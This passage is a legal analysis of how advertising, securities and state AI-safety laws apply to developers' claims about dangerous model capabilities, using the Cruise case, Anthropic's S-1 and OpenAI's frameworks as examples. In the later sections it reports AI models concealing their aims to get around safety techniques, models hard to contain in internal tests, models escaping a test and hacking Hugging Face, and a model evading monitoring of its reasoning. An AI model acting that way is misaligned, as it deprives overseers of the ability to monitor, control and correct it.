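If the developer gave the same assurance only to government safety officials, section 5 would probably not apply, because no consumer received it. A public system card is a less clear case. Business customers read system cards, so the FTC could treat one as a statement to buyers, but it would still have to show that the claim was material, meaning likely to affect a buyer's choice. A bank comparing two models for its security team might care a great deal about their hacking ability, but a person who wants help with emails probably wouldn't choose differently after learning that the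 model could help an expert make a virus.

The FTC presumes that safety information is material, which might help in challenging AI developers' safety claims, although a company could argue that the presumption covers only dangers to its customers, not to other people. California's lawsuit over OpenAI's safety statements raises the related question of how far state law extends.

| Legal route | Who can use it | What it can achieve | When it could reach understated danger |
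|---|---|---|---|
| Section 5 of the FTC Act | The FTC | Limits on future claims, notices to customers and sometimes payments | The developer misled buyers about a danger that mattered to them |
| State consumer statutes | State officials and customers | Changes to advertising, and money for customers or the state | Much the same, but a class may have to show that all its members saw the claim |
| Lanham Act | Competitors | An order stopping the advertisement, damages and the advertiser's profits | A false safety claim cost a competitor business |
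| NAD review | Mainly competitors | A recommendation that the company can ignore | The developer made the safety claim in advertising |

Omissions are even harder to challenge. Under the FTC's policy, an omission is deceptive only if it makes something else misleading. A developer that markets a model as excellent at programming, without mentioning that it can also hack, has not misled anyone about the model's programming ability. If a criminal then uses the model to break into a hospital's computers, the hospital may not have bought anything from the developer or seen its advertising, so the hospital would probably have no claim under consumer law.

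## What securities law requires developers to tell investors

If an AI developer misleads the market about a model's dangers and its share price falls when the truth comes out, its shareholders may have a claim, even if people harmed by the model have none under consumer law. Investors have two main federal claims. The Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC's) Rule 10b-5 covers fraud in connection with buying or selling any security. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 covers errors in a registration statement, the document a company files before it sells shares to the public.

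### Fraud and false registration statements

Under Rule 10b-5, investors must show that the defendant misstated or left out a material fact, acted with scienter, and did so in connection with trading in a security. They must also show that they relied on the misstatement and that it caused them to lose money. They usually prove this link by pointing to a fall in the share price when the truth emerged.

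Reliance is easier to prove in a securities case than in a consumer case. Unlike Tesla's customers, investors in a heavily traded stock seldom have to show that they all saw the statement, because courts presume that the market price reflected the company's public statements.

Scienter, meaning intent to deceive or recklessness about misleading investors, is much harder to show. Since 1995, Congress has required investors' complaints to state specific facts that make scienter at least as convincing as any innocent explanation. Investors generally have to do this before they can demand the company's internal documents, so they depend on former employees, leaks and published records. Safety reports that developers file under the new state laws could become another source.

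Section 11 is stricter on the company. Hunton's *Omnicare Clarifies Standards for Liability for Statements of Opinion Under Section 11* explains that buyers do not have to prove intent to defraud or reliance. Directors and the banks that sell the shares can escape liability by showing that they investigated carefully, but the company has no such defense.

Two limits narrow liability under section 11. Damages depend on how far the shares have fallen below the buyer's purchase price or the offering price, whichever is lower, so a buyer whose shares are worth more than that has little to claim. Buyers must also trace their shares to the registration statement. In *AI-Related Claims and Other Securities Litigation Trends to Watch*, Skadden expected lawyers to contest this requirement in 2026. Tracing is usually simple just after a company's first sale of shares, when only registered shares are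 trading, but it gets difficult once employees and early investors start selling their unregistered shares.

| | Rule 10b-5 | Section 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | Investors who traded, and the SEC | Buyers who can trace their shares to the registration statement |
| Which statements it covers | Any statement connected with trading, including an interview | Only the registration statement |
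| State of mind | Intent or recklessness | None, if the defendant is the company |
| What it achieves | Damages for investors, or penalties and court orders for the SEC | Damages, up to the offering price |
| Which misstatement it catches | Overstated ability or understated danger, if it matters to investors | The same |

### Silence, opinions and forecasts

Macquarie Infrastructure owned a business that stored fuel, including a high-sulfur oil that new international shipping rules were about to make much less useful. Investors complained that the company had not disclosed how much of its storage depended on that oil, though an SEC rule arguably required it to. In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L.P.* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that Rule 10b-5(b), which covers misstatements, lets investors sue over half-truths but not pure omissions. Justice Sotomayor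 compared a pure omission to a child who doesn't tell his parents that he ate a whole cake, and a half-truth to one who tells them he had dessert.

So a developer probably doesn't violate that part of the rule by telling investors nothing about its model's hacking ability. But it may well violate it if it reads a report on how testers got past its safeguards and then tells investors the safeguards reliably stop hackers.

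The SEC can punish a company for leaving out something that its rules require, and the omission may create liability under section 11, according to a summary on JD Supra. The rules require companies to describe what makes their shares risky and which known trends may affect their business, but no SEC rule specifically requires them to disclose the results of tests for dangerous capabilities.

The Supreme Court has held that an opinion does not violate section 11 merely because it turns out to be wrong. In that case, Omnicare, a pharmacy company, had said in a registration statement that it believed its contracts with drug makers were legal, and the federal government later argued that some were not. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council* (2015) explains that a company can still be liable if it did not sincerely hold the opinion. It can also be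 liable if it left out facts about its inquiry or knowledge that conflict with what a reasonable investor would take the opinion to mean.

Suppose a developer writes in its registration statement, "We believe our model cannot help anyone build a biological weapon". Investors would probably assume that somebody had tested this. If nobody had, the statement could be misleading even if the executives sincerely believed it. This rule is a little like the substantiation requirement for advertisers, but investors have to find out for themselves how little basis the company had for its claim.

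Congress also protects forecasts against private lawsuits. A public company is generally safe if it identifies a statement as a forecast and adds meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. If it omits the warnings, investors must still prove that the speaker actually knew the forecast was false. Neither protection covers statements of present fact, so a developer may be protected when it says its next model will do a week's work unsupervised, but not when it says its current model already does.

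The statutory protection excludes initial public offerings (IPOs), a company's first sale of shares to the public. Investors have the least independent information about a company at that point, and the company has the most reason to exaggerate. A company going public can still argue under older court decisions that its warnings were specific enough to make a forecast harmless.

Puffery remains a common reason for dismissal. In 2023, a federal judge in Ohio ruled in a suit against Upstart, an online lender, that describing its AI lending model as "fairly magical" was puffery. The judge let investors proceed over the claim that the model had a significant advantage over traditional credit scores.

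### The Cruise crash

The fullest example of these rules being applied to an AI capability is Cruise, a driverless taxi company that was mostly owned by General Motors (GM). In 2021, Cruise was worth about $30 billion, more than half of GM's market value, so any statement about how well its cars drove also bore on the value of GM's shares.

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car with nobody in it. The car ran over her and stopped. It did not detect that she was underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

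Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, learned of the dragging within hours. He had insisted on approving anything that went to the press, according to a law firm's internal investigation that Cruise later published. The company then gave journalists a video that ended before the dragging and told them the car had stopped immediately after hitting her.

Cruise also had to report the crash to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. According to the Justice Department's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, Cruise employees summarized the crash on a video call the morning after the crash without mentioning the dragging. They tried to show a video that included it, but that part failed to play. The written report Cruise submitted that afternoon also left out the dragging, although the form asked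 for details of what happened after the crash. Cruise gave NHTSA the complete video the same day, but never corrected the report and omitted the dragging again in a second report ten days after the crash.

Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty for submitting incomplete crash reports, to meet with the agency every quarter, and to report on how its cars were performing. It also admitted to a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record to influence an investigation, and paid a $500,000 fine. Prosecutors agreed to drop the charge if Cruise met their conditions for three years.

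Two million dollars was small compared with what Cruise had been worth, and the company lost far more when California suspended its permits on October 24, 2023. The criminal case is still a useful warning for AI developers, because handing over the video did not excuse the false report. If a developer gave officials thousands of pages of raw test logs but left the worst result out of its summary, it could not safely rely on the logs as a defense. But prosecutors had an easier case against Cruise because federal rules required it to describe the crash in writing.

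### What the judge let investors argue

GM's investors sued over the crash statements and two and a half years of earlier claims about the technology. In *In re General Motors Company Securities Litigation* (2025), also known as *Shamoon v. GM*, Judge Shalina Kumar of the federal court in eastern Michigan decided which parts of the lawsuit could continue. At that stage, a judge assumes the investors' factual allegations are true.

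Executives had repeatedly called Cruise's cars "fully driverless". The investors alleged that Cruise had 1.5 workers per vehicle, who stepped in to help every 2.5 to 5 miles. Judge Kumar dismissed the claim because GM and Cruise had consistently explained that the phrase meant a car with no safety driver inside. Cruise had also disclosed that people helped the cars remotely.

Kumar reached a different conclusion about the claim that the cars had "Level 4" autonomy, holding that it could be false if the investors' allegations were true. The engineering standard that defines the term requires a Level 4 system to do all the driving itself within the conditions it is designed for, and to bring the car to a safe stop when it can't continue. The investors alleged that remote workers directed the cars 2% to 4% of the time, and that cars often stalled in traffic until somebody fetched them.

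The law firm Cooley (2026) took the ruling as a lesson in how technical jargon can hurt a company, but fairly plain English can too. Dan Ammann, Vogt's predecessor, had told investors that the cars drove with "the human out of the loop", and Kumar thought investors could reasonably take this to mean no human help at all. A claim about an AI model is therefore risky whenever it is clear enough to check.

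Ammann still got that claim dismissed, because the investors alleged no specific facts suggesting that he knew it was false. But according to former employees, Vogt received monthly figures on remote assistance and a call about every breakdown, "almost every night". Kumar therefore let the Level 4 claim continue against Vogt, Cruise and its chief operating officer, Wayne West. She dismissed it against GM's executives, including its chief executive, Mary Barra. Barra had attended Cruise's board meetings and received regular updates, but nothing in the complaint showed that those updates had included the damaging facts.

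A safety researcher at an AI company may know that a model failed a test when the finance chief tells investors that it passed. The investors will struggle to prove fraud unless they can show that the finance chief, or another senior manager involved in the statement, knew of the failure or recklessly ignored it.

Kumar also dismissed claims based on statements that the cars were safer than human drivers, because the complaint contained no comparable figures for humans. Erratic driving by a Cruise car did not prove that people drive better. Investors challenging a claim that one AI model is safer than its rivals would similarly need evidence about the rivals.

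For the crash statements, Kumar considered what Cruise had told regulators as well as the press. Cruise argued that it had kept quiet in public to focus on its investigation and on talking to regulators. But it had withheld the full video from some of those regulators, and Kumar saw no legitimate reason for that or for continuing to give journalists a misleading account. She found a cover-up at least as plausible as the innocent explanation, so the claim survived against Cruise and Vogt. Giving different accounts to different audiences helped the investors establish Cruise's scienter.

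Cruise also objected that it had been talking to journalists, not to people trading GM's shares. Kumar rejected this because analysts would have used the information to value GM, and she cited an earlier case about technical claims in medical journals. By the same reasoning, a system card or a benchmark post could count as a statement to investors if analysts use it to value the developer.

In February 2026, Kumar dismissed the last claims against GM and its executives. Bloomberg Law's *GM, Executives Escape Investors’ Claims Over Cruise Robotaxis* (2026) reported that the statements still at issue, about Cruise being ready to earn money without more research, had come from Cruise's people. GM's law firm, Paul, Weiss, had pointed out that the investors had agreed to hold each defendant responsible only for its own words. At the end of May, the investors asked Kumar to let them sue as a class,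 according to Law360's *Shamoon, et al v. General Motors Company et al*. Her rulings allowed some of the claims to proceed but did not find that Cruise had committed fraud.

### How often investors win

Cornerstone Research's *Securities Class Action Filings 2025 Year in Review* counted 16 AI-related class actions by investors in 2025, one more than in 2024. The firm's category is broader than AI washing because it includes chipmakers and data-center builders. Judging from its percentages, investors filed 36 such cases from 2021 to 2024. By the end of 2025, courts had dismissed 14 of them, companies had settled eight, and 14 were still pending. These numbers are too small to show whether AI-related suits fare better or worse than others.

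The pace of filings then picked up. Cornerstone Research's *Securities Class Action Filings 2026 Midyear Assessment* (2026) counted 15 more in the first half of 2026. All 15 included claims under section 10(b), the statute behind Rule 10b-5, and only one also included a section 11 claim.

The government has mostly pursued cruder exaggeration. In March 2024, the SEC settled its first AI-washing cases with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, which paid a combined $400,000. Delphia had claimed that its AI used clients' data to choose investments, an ability it did not have. The SEC relied on its rules for investment advisers, so it did not have to show that any client had lost money.

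In April 2025, federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder of a shopping app called Nate, with securities fraud and wire fraud. They alleged that he raised more than $40 million by telling investors that AI completed customers' purchases, when workers in the Philippines were completing them by hand. The ban on securities fraud covers private fundraising, so it applies to companies like Nate whose shares do not trade on an exchange.

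Investors in private companies can also use state law. Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Rejects AI Washing and Hype in Fraud Case* (2026) describes a ruling by Kathaleen McCormick, the chief judge of Delaware's Court of Chancery, a leading US business court. She granted partial summary judgment, deciding part of the case without a trial. According to the analysis, a company that attracts investment by presenting its AI as a working product when it isn't one can be liable for fraud, and cannot always defend its claims as puffery.

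### Anthropic's registration statement

Anthropic published its S-1 registration statement on October 26, 2026. Its risk section ran to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*).

Anthropic told investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that people inside the company shared this concern. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quoted several more specific warnings. Anthropic's models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly do its research, including safety research. If they were misaligned (pursuing goals the company did not intend), they could undermine that work or end up "operating outside of our intended controls". Anthropic added that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, partly by concealing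 their aims, and that it might become less able to measure how well aligned they are.

The same abilities are central to the company's plans. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, took Anthropic's core business plan to be "closing the loop", meaning having AI systems improve their successors, and noted the company's warning that it would lose to rivals if it failed. In his view, Anthropic had played down the danger considerably by mentioning existential risk only briefly and treating alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem. Mills had called the warnings some of the most extreme in the history of IPOs. Both descriptions could be fair, since a warning can be extreme for an IPO and still milder than what the company's own researchers say.

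On September 8, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". The next day, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with him. According to State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026), Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within the decade at more than 10% and wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. He also said that the risk from current models was low.

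If investors sued, they could probably use Hubinger's post as Anthropic's own statement, but not Coxon's if he had already left. Anthropic evidently anticipated this problem and warned in its S-1 that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation" (Chakravorti, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*).

Anthropic has presented itself to customers as the most careful developer. Its reassurance about Fable 5's new classifier, for instance, is compatible with the S-1, because it was about one way outsiders could misuse one product, while the S-1's warnings about concealment were about what the models might do on their own.

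Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19. Five days later, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026), Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. It also reported that many employees no longer thought the strongest of these models could be released safely. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not by itself make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

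### What would make a mismatch unlawful

To sue over the Axios report, an investor would first need to identify a sentence in the registration statement that was false or misleading when the document took effect, just before the shares began trading. Hubinger's views do not show that any sentence was, because he was giving an opinion about future systems, and Anthropic had told investors about the same danger and acknowledged that its own people worried about it. His remark would be more damaging if the company had claimed to know how to align superintelligence.

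Investors have a stronger case against the warnings about what models "could" do. Courts have held that a company can mislead investors by describing a danger as merely possible when it has already happened. In 2023, the federal appeals court that covers California allowed such a suit against Facebook, which had warned that outsiders might misuse its users' data when it already knew that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had done so. If Anthropic's models had already escaped its controls in internal tests, a warning that they might do so could be a half-truth.

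Anthropic would have a good answer to an investor who claimed its registration statement was false, because it also disclosed as a present fact that its models had become better at evading safety techniques. The investor would need to know what happened in the tests and when. A model that was difficult to control in an artificial exercise is quite different from one that escaped control, and a test run after the registration statement took effect could not have made the statement false.

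The omitted fact would also have to be material. An investor who has already read that AI might end humanity might not care about another alarming test result. But an investor would probably care a great deal that Anthropic couldn't safely sell its best model, since that would affect its revenue. Omissions about risks to the business may therefore be easier to litigate than omissions about risks to the public.

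Employees' doubts would matter more if the S-1 contained a confident opinion about safety. In *Omnicare*, the Supreme Court gave the example of a company that says it believes its conduct is legal after six senior lawyers approve it and one junior lawyer disagrees. The company need not mention the junior lawyer. An AI developer would find it much harder to justify leaving out widespread doubt among the people who build and test its models, or doubt from its head of alignment science.

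Showing a recoverable loss is another obstacle for investors. Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each. They fell below that price within a week, but Fortune reported that they stood about 45% above it on December 4, so buyers who still held them then would have had little or nothing to recover under section 11. For a Rule 10b-5 claim, an investor would have to show that the news about unreleased models, rather than ordinary trading, caused a fall in the price, and would also have to prove scienter.

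Securities disclosure rules would not require Anthropic to make its models safer. A company can comply by accurately warning investors of a danger, even if it does nothing about it, and a more frightening warning generally protects the company better. Chakravorti objects that Anthropic accounted for the harm AI might do to its shareholders but not to everyone else. Anthropic told investors that the insurance industry as a whole might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Shareholders can consider that when deciding what to pay for the stock, but people injured in such an incident could not sue under section 11 or Rule 10b-5 unless they had also traded the shares.

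## Laws that forbid false statements about dangerous capabilities

Advertising law protects buyers, and securities law protects people who trade shares. Since January 1, 2026, California has also banned certain false statements about catastrophic risk, no matter who hears them. The state can penalize a developer for such a statement even if the developer told regulators, customers and courts the same thing, a case that estoppel does not cover.

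The ban is part of the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). As *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains, the state trusts AI companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies then verify the companies' claims. The act provides less for verification than for trust, because legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits before they passed the bill.

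### Which developers and which dangers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose AI model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Later fine-tuning counts toward that total. A large frontier developer also had, together with its affiliates, revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of the bill's duties apply only to large frontier developers.

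Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped the control of its developer or user.

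SB 53's cyberattack clause covers only attacks without meaningful human oversight, so a model that helps a human hacker at every step may create no catastrophic risk as the law defines it. The June dispute over Anthropic's Fable 5 was about roughly that kind of help, and a false statement about such help might well fall outside SB 53.

The legislature also excluded the risk posed by information that people can already get in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. This exclusion would therefore not have covered Anthropic's argument in June that other companies' models could do what Fable 5 had done.

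### What a developer publishes and what it files confidentially

A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. In the framework, the developer describes how it approaches ten subjects, including the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities, the precautions it takes when a model reaches them, and the risks of using its models inside the company. The developer chooses the thresholds. It must review the framework every year, and if it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

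A developer must also publish a transparency report whenever it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of one. In the report, a large developer must summarize the catastrophic-risk assessments it carried out under its framework, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A developer can meet the reporting requirement by including the required information in a system card.

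Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. Every frontier developer must report a critical safety incident, such as a loss of control that injures someone, to the office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

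The internal-use summaries and the incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. From 2027, the office will publish anonymized information about incidents once a year.

The confidentiality rules may hinder enforcement. The office must restrict the internal-use summaries to staff with a specific need to know. SB 53 expressly lets it share incident reports and employees' reports with other agencies, but doesn't list the summaries. The attorney general, who alone can sue, may therefore never see a summary that could be the best evidence that a developer's public statement was false. He could presumably demand it in an investigation, but he would first need a reason to investigate.

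Developers may also redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must keep the full version for five years and describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as the reasons for the redaction allow. Readers can therefore usually tell that something is missing, so a redaction is less misleading than a silent omission.

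### The ban on false statements

SB 53 prohibits all frontier developers from making "materially false or misleading" statements about the catastrophic risks their models pose or how they manage those risks. It also prohibits large developers from misleading anyone about whether they have implemented and complied with their frameworks. A claim about capabilities or safeguards can violate the ban if it bears on catastrophic risk.

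The ban should cover an interview, a sales presentation or a letter to a federal official, because the legislature did not limit it to published documents or to a particular audience. The attorney general does not have to show that anyone relied on the statement, bought anything or lost money. A developer could also break the law by exaggerating how dangerous its model is. If it told investors that its model could guide a novice through making a nerve agent, knowing that the model couldn't, it would have made a false statement about catastrophic risk.

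SB 53 does not define "material". In advertising and securities law, whether a statement is material depends on what its audience was deciding, but the audience for a blog post about catastrophic risk may include officials, customers and people who will never use the model. A court would probably ask whether the truth could have changed how some of them responded to the danger, though this will remain uncertain until a judge rules on it.

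The ban does not apply to a statement that was both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. Suppose a safety manager sincerely tells a newspaper that a model cannot help anyone make a biological weapon, after two engineers have tested it for an afternoon. He spoke in good faith, but a court could easily find the statement unreasonable. The standard is therefore much easier for the state to meet than scienter, which investors must prove in a fraud case, and it gives developers a reason to test before they reassure anyone.

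Weak elicitation is also a risky basis for denying a capability under SB 53. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to satisfy that law, OpenAI says it treats the result of a one-time attempt to elicit a capability as a lower bound on what the model can do. The company would find it hard to argue later that a single failed test made it reasonable to say that a model lacked an ability.

### A penalty of at most $1 million

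The attorney general can ask a court for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Competitors, customers and victims cannot sue for this penalty. The same maximum applies if a large developer fails to publish a required document, report an incident or follow its own framework.

Legislators first set the maximum penalty at $10 million, then cut it to answer opponents' concerns, according to a list of late changes in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). They also added the good-faith exception, removed audits that would have begun in 2030, and took assessments of internally used models out of the public reports.

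A million-dollar penalty is very little to a company like OpenAI. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher's article on the findings of the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, put OpenAI's value at $730 billion. The total penalty could grow if a court counted each repetition of a false claim as a separate violation, but SB 53 does not specify how to count violations. A finding that a developer had lied about catastrophic risk might hurt it more through lost trust than through the penalty, and could help investors suing over the same statement.

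SB 53 bans every frontier developer from misstating catastrophic risk, but only large ones face the penalty. A start-up with $400 million in revenue could break the law by lying about this risk and owe nothing under the act, although other laws might still apply. The act also doesn't provide for a court order making a developer correct a false statement.

### New York, Connecticut and the European Union

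New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version in December 2025 and a heavily amended one on March 27, 2026. According to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the amendments removed a requirement for yearly independent audits and a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

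The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same ban on false statements as California's law, with the same exception. Pao and colleagues read the ban as covering the confidential reports that developers send to the state, and nothing in the wording suggests otherwise. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the attorney general can seek these penalties, and the legislature expressly declined to create a private right to sue.

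New York's handling of confidential information should make contradictions easier to find, because a new office in the Department of Financial Services will receive both the incident reports and the internal-use summaries. The office must consider sending them to the attorney general. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, which leaves them less time to settle on a favorable account. The department can also write more rules, a power that California did not give its Office of Emergency Services.

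Illinois has enacted a law of the same general type, covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

Connecticut's governor signed SB 5 on May 27, 2026. Since October 1, the law has barred frontier developers from retaliating against employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risk. From January 2027, large developers must also have an anonymous channel for such concerns. Kilpatrick's *Connecticut Enacts New AI Legislation* notes that, unlike California, the state does not require safety plans, model evaluations or public transparency reports.

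SB 5 may still help expose false statements. It requires large developers to give their officers and directors quarterly summaries of employees' reports, and Pao and colleagues warn that investors could use those summaries to show that executives knew the truth. Investors lacked such proof against General Motors' executives in the Cruise litigation. The Connecticut summaries could provide it if investors managed to obtain them.

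The European Union's AI Act allows much larger fines for false statements than SB 53 does, but only for answers to official requests for information. The European Commission can fine a provider of a general-purpose AI model that intentionally or negligently gives an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer to a formal request. The maximum fine is 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with turnover of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million. For such answers to national authorities, the maximum is lower, at €7.5 million or 1% of turnover.

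Under the Act's timetable, the Commission gained the power to fine general-purpose model providers on August 2, 2026. The fine for false information applies only to responses to a request, so it does not cover a misleading blog post or a boast to investors. But it also covers "incomplete" information, which is an advantage over the American statutes. A developer that is asked about its cyberattack tests and sends only the reassuring results could be fined even if everything it sent was true.

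### Lying to a federal agency

The main federal rule is a criminal statute, 18 U.S.C. § 1001. Anyone who knowingly and willfully makes a materially false statement in a matter within the federal government's jurisdiction can go to prison, normally for up to five years. A court can also fine a company. A statement is material if it could influence the agency's decision, whether or not it did. The statute does not cover what a party or its lawyer tells a judge in a court case.

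A false statement can violate the statute even if the speaker was not under oath and had no duty to speak. In *United States v. Rodgers* (1984), a man telephoned the FBI to say that his wife had been kidnapped, and later told the Secret Service that she was involved in a plot to kill the president. Both stories were false. His wife had left him, and he wanted help finding her. Nobody had required him to call, but the Supreme Court held that the statute applied because both agencies had authority to investigate such reports.

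AI developers share models with the federal government voluntarily under the June 2026 executive order. But a developer that sent the National Security Agency a doctored test score could not defend itself by arguing that it didn't have to send anything.

The statute also punishes people who conceal a material fact by a "trick, scheme, or device", but courts have generally required that the person had a legal duty to disclose it. In 2008, a federal appeals court in Washington overturned the concealment convictions of David Safavian, an official who had asked for ethics advice about a golf trip with a lobbyist without describing all their dealings. The court held that voluntarily asking for advice did not oblige him to reveal everything relevant.

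By the same reasoning, a developer that volunteers nine good test results and withholds a bad tenth is at much less legal risk than one that falsifies the tenth. It would lose that protection if it told the agency that the nine were its only results. Prosecutors must also prove that the developer knew that its statement was false and that its conduct was unlawful, so honest but careless testing is not a crime under this section.

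| Law | Who can use it | What they must prove | Maximum penalty | Which misstatement it catches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, in force | California's attorney general | A materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, its management or compliance with the framework, outside the good-faith exception | $1 million per violation, for large developers | Overstated or understated danger, to any audience |
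| RAISE, from January 2027 | New York's attorney general | The same | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | The same |
| EU AI Act, fines available since August 2026 | The European Commission | An intentionally or negligently incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer to a formal request | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Either, but only in the answer |
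| 18 U.S.C. § 1001, in force | Federal prosecutors | A knowing and willful lie that could influence the government | Normally five years in prison, and fines | Either, but only to the federal government |

### OpenAI's two frameworks

The first prominent accusations under SB 53 have mostly been about whether companies follow their own frameworks. On May 28, 2026, OpenAI published the *Frontier Governance Framework* and designated it as the company's framework under California law. The company also kept its older Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) called the "foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks.

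In the new document, OpenAI addresses four categories of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It sets out three tiers for each category except manipulation, where it says its approach is still exploratory. In the top tier for loss of control, a model outperforms the best human experts on most complex projects, and nobody can reliably rule out that it is evading human control.

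The Midas Project alleges that OpenAI has broken SB 53 at least three times. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI had assigned no tiers in any category for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI had instead assessed the models under its Preparedness Framework, and rated Astra "critical", the highest level, for cybersecurity. But the Midas Project says that framework includes no assessment of loss of control.

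The omission attracted attention because OpenAI had recently lost control of its models. According to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), the models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. After the incident, in August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed.

OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance. It said it publishes its findings in system cards and safety frameworks, and that the Frontier Governance Framework explains how its existing practices fit particular legal requirements.

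OpenAI promises to estimate risks using tiers only "where appropriate and practicable", and never expressly promises to publish the tier it chooses. It is firmer about how it decides whether to accept a model's remaining risk, saying "we review the risk tiers for each systemic risk category". SB 53 then requires the company to publish summaries of the assessments it conducts under the framework, along with their results.

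If OpenAI placed Astra in a tier, the tier seems to be a result that it should have summarized. If it didn't, it would need to explain why tiers were not appropriate or practicable for three releases in a row. It could answer that California requires a summary of the results but not a tier number. That would be reasonable if its system cards contained the same information in another form.

Forlini describes a "critical" model as one that can carry out advanced cyberattacks autonomously. This is close to OpenAI's description of its top cyber tier, so an informed reader could arguably guess which cyber tier Astra belongs in. The complaint about the missing manipulation tier is weak because OpenAI never defined any tiers for manipulation and California's definition of catastrophic risk does not mention it.

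The allegation is strongest on loss of control, which that definition expressly includes. OpenAI reported in Astra's system card that the model could evade monitoring of its written reasoning under adversarial conditions, mostly when testers told it to. That ability is one feature of the middle tier for loss of control, but the public cannot tell from this finding whether Astra has reached that tier. OpenAI can also point out that its framework describes most of the loss-of-control tiers as exploratory. Based on the published documents, the Midas Project's case on this point is plausible but not certain.

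If the attorney general agreed, he could seek a penalty without proving that OpenAI had said anything false, because failing to follow the framework or to publish a compliant report is a separate violation. The ban on false statements also covers OpenAI's statement that it is confident of its compliance, but the company would have a good chance of showing that the statement was reasonable because the wording is so ambiguous.

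### Which promises count

OpenAI had made a similar argument about ambiguity in February, when the Midas Project complained about the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model high-risk for cybersecurity, and the Midas Project said the Preparedness Framework therefore required safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that the safeguards were needed only if the model could also operate independently for long periods, which the company believed it could not (Fortune, 2026). Gallagher objects that OpenAI admits it has no robust way to measure that ability, and cites two outside commentators who found the wording perfectly clear.

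Vague wording helps the company that wrote it by making a later claim of compliance easier to defend. A company can also keep its firmest promises in a document that it does not designate for the state. According to Gallagher, Anthropic did something like this just before SB 53 took effect. It published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework with risk tiers but no binding precautions, and left its more detailed commitments in its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. In February 2026, it dropped that policy's central promise to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds.

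A document may count as a framework under SB 53 regardless of its label. The law defines a framework as documented protocols for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risks, which fairly describes OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI also writes that its two frameworks "together" describe its practices. The attorney general could argue that both are binding, although a court might hold a company only to the document it had designated.

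The ban on false statements applies even if OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has no legal force of its own. OpenAI has told the public that it will slow or stop work on systems it cannot adequately safeguard, as the framework requires. If it knew it did not intend to, it would be misstating how it manages catastrophic risk.

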